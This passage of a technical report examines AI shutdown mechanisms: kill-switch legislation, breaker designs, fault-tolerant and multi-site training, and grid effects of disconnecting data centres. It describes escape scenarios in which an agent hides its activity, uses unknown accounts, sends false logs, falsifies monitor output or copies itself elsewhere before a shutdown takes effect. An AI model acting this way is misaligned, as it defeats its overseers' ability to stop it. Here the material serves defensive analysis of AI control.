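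The bill does not require a switch on the chip or give the government direct control of one. The order goes to the company, whose staff carry it out with whatever technical means they have, which could be entirely software. Officials check afterwards through audits, operating data or inspections. The announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". However, the 13 July text only requires the Secretary to consider throttling when writing the rules.

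The bill would cover only a few companies. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and brought their operator at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill's definitions might therefore exclude that breach, even though it made the bill topical.

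The bill does not give anyone any power yet. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse.

California is at an earlier stage. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), asking a state agency to study several changes to the law. One would require frontier models to have a "kill switch" and an independent organisation to verify continually that it works. This verification resembles the regular testing a breaker needs, but the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving such organisations. The order does not authorise anyone to shut down a model.

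Newsom's office released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, but the recommendations have no legal force until legislators act on them.

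An official with legal authority still has to send the order to an organisation that can stop the incident, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that this may not be the one that developed the model. Someone has to find where the incident comes from, choose the least disruptive way to halt it, contact whoever controls that mechanism and check that it worked. These steps take much longer than the microsecond in which Forzani's circuit checks a message. The federal bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident.

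### Adding a command to a passive breaker

A designer can add an outside command without giving up the breaker's passive protection. Suppose a thermal-magnetic breaker on a rack's DC feed has an undervoltage release, which trips the breaker when the release loses voltage. Plain wires connect the release to two key-operated switches in a locked control room, each held by a different person. If the switches are in series, either person can stop the rack by opening one. If they are in parallel, both people must open theirs to stop it. Neither arrangement uses software. If someone defeats the release by powering it from a battery, the bimetal still opens the breaker on an overload.

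This arrangement suits a site with a cooperative operator, where the main worry is the AI system itself. It is weak against an operator who turns uncooperative, because the operator can reach the breaker. A cryptographic design would be better in that case, if one existed. The arrangement can also fail through the release's power supply or the two key-holders, so a specifier should test the command path as often as the breaker.

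The key-holders can act on information that a bimetal strip can't detect, such as a call from a hospital whose network is under attack from the site. But most of their information about a running model comes from logs, monitors and other software, whose output the model might have falsified.

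## Judging whether a cutoff stops a job spread over many machines

A household breaker protects a cable because only current can overheat the cable, and all of that current passes through the breaker's contacts. The cable starts to cool as soon as the contacts part. Someone checking this protection needs to look at only one circuit.

An AI job is not tied to one wire, because copies of its data and programs may be in storage or on other machines when the power goes. A breaker on a rack's power feed protects that feed whatever the rack is computing. To judge whether the breaker would also stop the job, an assessor has to know where else the job could continue.

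### After one accelerator loses power

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe what happens at Meta when an accelerator drops out of a synchronised training run:

1. The other accelerators wait for results that never arrive, and the whole job stalls.
2. Monitoring software finds the silent machine, and the scheduler removes it from the job.
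3. A spare takes its place. Spares held ready for this purpose avoid most of a wait that could otherwise reach five minutes.
4. All the machines set up their connections again. This takes 17 seconds with 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
5. The accelerators load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

The cutoff leaves the job's checkpoint untouched. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends saving a checkpoint every 5 to 10 minutes to drives inside the machines, copying it to shared storage elsewhere, and keeping the last three.

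This sequence does not depend on why the machine stopped responding. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that isolates suspect machines quickly, without first finding the exact fault, because a long diagnosis could leave thousands of accelerators idle. The system would treat a machine disconnected by a thermal trip like one with a broken memory chip. Protective trips would also add little to the usual interruptions. Only three of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify involved cooling or thermal parts.

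Large jobs make good progress despite frequent failures:

| Training job | Accelerators | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | No separate count | 97% |
| Meta's recurring job, reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 95–97% |
| Meta, synchronous training, 2026 | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
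| Meta, fault-tolerant training, 2026 | About 98,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

The Llama 3 figures and ByteDance's 97 per cent come from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). ByteDance also counted 38,236 explicit failures in three months, or about one every 3.4 minutes, so the count presumably covers many jobs.

Cutting the power rules out the fastest kind of recovery. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that keeps a job's working state in the memory of the machine where a program crashed, so that a new program on the same hardware can pick it up. Removing the power erases that memory, and the job has to fall back on a checkpoint and a spare machine. The extra delay can be short. With 64 A100s and standby programs ready on spare machines, Kim and colleagues measured recovery in 88 seconds, 53 of them spent repeating lost work.

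### How many trips would halt a job

The 44 per cent in the table is the share of time left for synchronous training at the largest scale. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10, only 8 minutes are left for training. If interruptions came every 10 minutes, the job would make no progress, even with plenty of spares.

Meta divides the job into 10 to 20 replicas. Each holds a complete copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data and combines its results with the others' at the end of each step. When an accelerator fails, only its replica restarts, and that replica then copies the current state from a healthy one. This cuts the stall after each failure from ten minutes to three.

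Suppose the earlier cluster of 1,400 racks runs a job that needs 1,360 of them and keeps 40 as spares. The job could be fully synchronous or have 16 replicas of 85 racks each. The table shows what remains if a number of rack breakers open at once and nobody resets them.

| Racks tripped | Fully synchronous job | Job with 16 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stalls for about 10 minutes, then resumes | One replica restarts while the others continue |
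| 16, one in each replica | Stalls, then resumes on spares | Every replica stalls, then all resume on spares |
| 41 | Cannot restart at its full size | 15 replicas; 94% of full speed |
| 700 | Cannot restart at its full size | 8 replicas; half speed |
| 1,316 | Cannot restart at its full size | Too few racks for even one replica |

So 41 simultaneous trips would halt the synchronous job, at least until its engineers reorganised it to run on fewer racks. Halting the other job permanently would take 1,316 trips, or 94 per cent of the cluster.

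Sixteen trips, one in each replica, could stall all the replicas for a while. If the trips fell on racks at random, hitting every replica would take about 54 on average. Meta saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, and a step lasts about 20 seconds, so the job would lose at most about 33 minutes of work plus the time needed to restart.

The example assumes that engineers can regroup the surviving racks freely. Meta keeps each replica within one building or zone because communication between buildings is slower, so a regrouped job would probably lose some speed. The spares would last longer if technicians reset tripped racks. If every rack returned to service within a day, 40 spares would be too few only when more than 40 racks were out at once, which would practically never happen by chance at the false-trip rate assumed earlier. However, a common cause, such as a failed cooling system,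 could open far more breakers together.

### Training at several sites

A cutoff that covers a whole building may still leave the job running. Salpekar and colleagues say that a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators inevitably spans several data-centre buildings, and Meta places different replicas in different buildings. Losing a building then removes some replicas and slows the job.

Those buildings are close together and have very fast links. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) allows much greater distances. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) explains that every site starts with the same copy of the model, trains alone for many steps, and then sends the others only the total change in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sites average these changes, apply the result and begin another round. This can reduce communication by a factor of up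 to 500, and developers have shown that it works for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) develops the method for jobs that must survive failures. A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds to send at 2 gigabits a second. That delay would be intolerable after every step but adds little if the sites exchange results only every few hundred steps.

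If a cutoff stopped one of four equal sites, the job would lose about a quarter of its speed and any work that site had done since its last exchange with the others. Someone who wanted to stop the whole run would have to find the other three sites. Ansari notes that software that recognises training becomes less accurate when a developer splits the work among several providers.

The public evidence doesn't yet show that the largest models can train this way. *DiLoCoX* (2025) extends low-communication training to models of more than 100 billion parameters, but a trillion-parameter model would take nearly an hour to send at 5 gigabits a second. A frontier run would need faster links, stronger compression or longer gaps between exchanges. An assessor should treat it as a real possibility that a mid-sized model is training across several distant sites. For a larger model, the assessor should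 ask the developer about links between sites.

### Why a finished model is harder to stop

A training run needs its accelerators to work together, but each copy of a finished model can run alone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its 501.3 billion parameters (weights).

At one byte per parameter, Beam's weights take up about 501 gigabytes. A 10-gigabit link could carry a copy in less than seven minutes, and one ordinary server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, could hold them. By contrast, Reflection AI used about 10,500 accelerators for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training.

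A breaker that disconnects one copy of a model does nothing to the others. If 1,000 servers are each running a copy and a cutoff opens on 999 of them, the last one can still answer requests at its usual speed. The cutoff has greatly reduced the number of requests the model can handle, but the remaining server still holds everything needed to make more copies. The number of servers shut down can therefore overstate the cutoff's success.

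Closed models are harder to copy because their developers keep the weights private. Someone would have to steal them, or the developer would have to license them for use on another firm's machines. But an AI agent may not need to move the weights, because the program that directs it is often small and can run on one computer while sending requests to a model on another. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

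### Cutting the power to a whole site

In a white paper that Brown University published in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six increasingly drastic responses to an AI system that has escaped human control.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the firm using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
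| 2 | Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
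| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses hardware abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the machines, and nobody has a complete list of the agent's accounts. Steps 2 and 3 therefore fail, even though the hardware is in a known building.

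The white paper concludes that under current American law, neither federal nor state officials could cut the power quickly enough for the sixth step to work. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually get a court order, but by then the agent could have copied itself elsewhere. The analysis covers only the United States and leaves aside a catastrophe so severe that officials might ignore the legal obstacles.

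A breaker inside the data centre belongs to the fourth step. A willing operator can open it at once without involving the utility, so a site that has one depends less on the sixth step. The breaker doesn't help if the operator refuses to open it.

The two backup-power events that Colgan and colleagues cite showed that the utility also can't count on stopping the machines. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, an uninterruptible power supply switches the load to batteries almost instantly when the grid voltage drops. The batteries last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries.

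Data centres can run on backup power for far longer than the minute that rack batteries provide. A substation fire in 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environment department (cited in Gottlieb, *Data Centers and Outages*). In July 2026 the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

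### What mass disconnection does to the grid

Turning off many data centres at once can disrupt the power grid. Power stations briefly supply more energy than is being used, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. Either rise can damage equipment or make other devices disconnect.

Data centres in Virginia have disconnected from the grid unexpectedly several times. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in July 2024 caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load switched to backup power. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) traces the loss to about 60 separate loads of 2 to 85 megawatts each.

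Most of the lasting loss of load came from a safety feature in some data centres that counts voltage dips and switches the site to backup power after a set number, typically three in a minute. The site then stays on backup until a person reconnects it. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid together and didn't return for hours, although the line's own protection had worked correctly throughout.

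A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a line failed mechanically. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published by PJM Inside Lines, gives the account of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 megawatts of load from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. In total, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, nearly 4 per cent of PJM's load at the time. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes and reported no significant harm to reliability.

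In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames designs that companies copied from campus to campus. Each site's settings made sense on their own, but thousands of similar devices reacted to the same event with nothing to stagger their responses. A government that required identical cutoffs in every data centre could create the same problem.

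Regulators are now trying to keep data centres connected during brief disturbances. A PJM executive called the present behaviour "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November. In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's draft rules would cover computing loads of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above.

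These rules cover accidental disconnections, but a deliberate shutdown would affect the grid the same way. The earlier cluster of 1,400 racks, at 80 kilowatts each, draws 112 megawatts. That is about a thousandth of the load PJM was carrying that morning, so the grid could easily absorb its loss. Shutting down several gigawatt campuses would be more like the July 2026 event, and the people ordering it should warn the grid operator and turn off the halls in stages.

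A staged shutdown takes nine minutes, which is long enough to copy a model of Beam's size over a 10-gigabit link. The operator can guard against this by cutting the outside network connections first. Unplugging those cables has no sudden effect on the grid, and Hall reports Vermeer's view that cutting the network alone may be enough.

### Where a local cutoff does most

The case for a local cutoff is much stronger for stopping a large training run at one known site. The run needs thousands of accelerators at once, with fast links between them, and its owner can't easily find a second set. *there may be powerful ai safety levers in the energy sector* argues more broadly that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts can't move the way software can, because it needs land, cooling, transformers and permits.

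The earlier run of 10²⁵ operations took about three days on 100,000 H100s. If a cutoff disconnected the whole cluster at the start, and the developer could find only 10,000 accelerators elsewhere, the same run would take about 29 days, giving investigators almost four weeks longer to act.

They would also have to secure the checkpoints. A checkpoint is larger than a finished model because it includes the running averages that guide training. Checkpoints typically take 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, so one for a model of Beam's size would be 6 to 8 terabytes. A 10-gigabit link could still copy one out in less than two hours.

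Vermeer also thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026, as long as defenders knew where the system was running. Distributed training and copied weights are good reasons to doubt that a local cutoff will work everywhere, but it can still be useful at a site where neither is present. An assessor can find out much of this in advance by asking the operator for the number of spare racks, the locations of all checkpoints and weight copies, and a list of the site's outside links.

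### A shared trip line

Separate breakers can't stop a job that replaces each lost rack with a spare. A designer could wire the breakers at one site together so that a trip in one opens them all. Each breaker would have an undervoltage release and an auxiliary contact that opens with the breaker. A single holding circuit would supply all the releases through the contacts in series. When any breaker tripped, its contact would cut the voltage to the releases, which would open the other breakers.

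The line needs no program and leaves the scheduler no spare racks. In the example with 16 replicas, one trip would do what otherwise takes 1,316 trips. The line would need a key-operated bypass for restarting the cluster, because the releases prevent the breakers from closing while the circuit has no voltage. Leaving the bypass on would disable the line, so the bypass needs a seal and an alarm.

The shared line introduces a new weakness, because any false trip or broken wire now stops the whole cluster. At the rates assumed earlier, the cluster has about 28 false trips and 14 broken wires a year. With the shared line, the whole cluster would go down every nine days on average, whereas without it the job would lose one rack and perhaps ten minutes each time. If each restart took six hours, the job would lose almost 3 per cent of the year. Anyone able to open one breaker or cut one wire could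 also shut down the cluster.

Relays could require two open breakers before activating the line. Two false trips would still overlap about twice a year if a tripped rack stays out for a day, or about once in 11 years if technicians reset each rack within an hour. However, a single genuine trip wouldn't activate the line, and false trips with a common cause still could.

A grid disturbance is one such cause. During the 2024 fault, voltage fell to 25–40 per cent of normal for up to 66 milliseconds. An undervoltage release may open at any voltage below 70 per cent of normal, so a holding circuit fed directly from the grid could have shut down the cluster. Similar circuits in other data centres could have opened at the same time. A battery or a short delay on the holding circuit would prevent this, provided someone tests it.

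The trip line reaches only the machines wired to it. If the job also runs at a site in another region, the trip signal would have to travel over a communications network, and equipment at that site would have to check that the signal was genuine.
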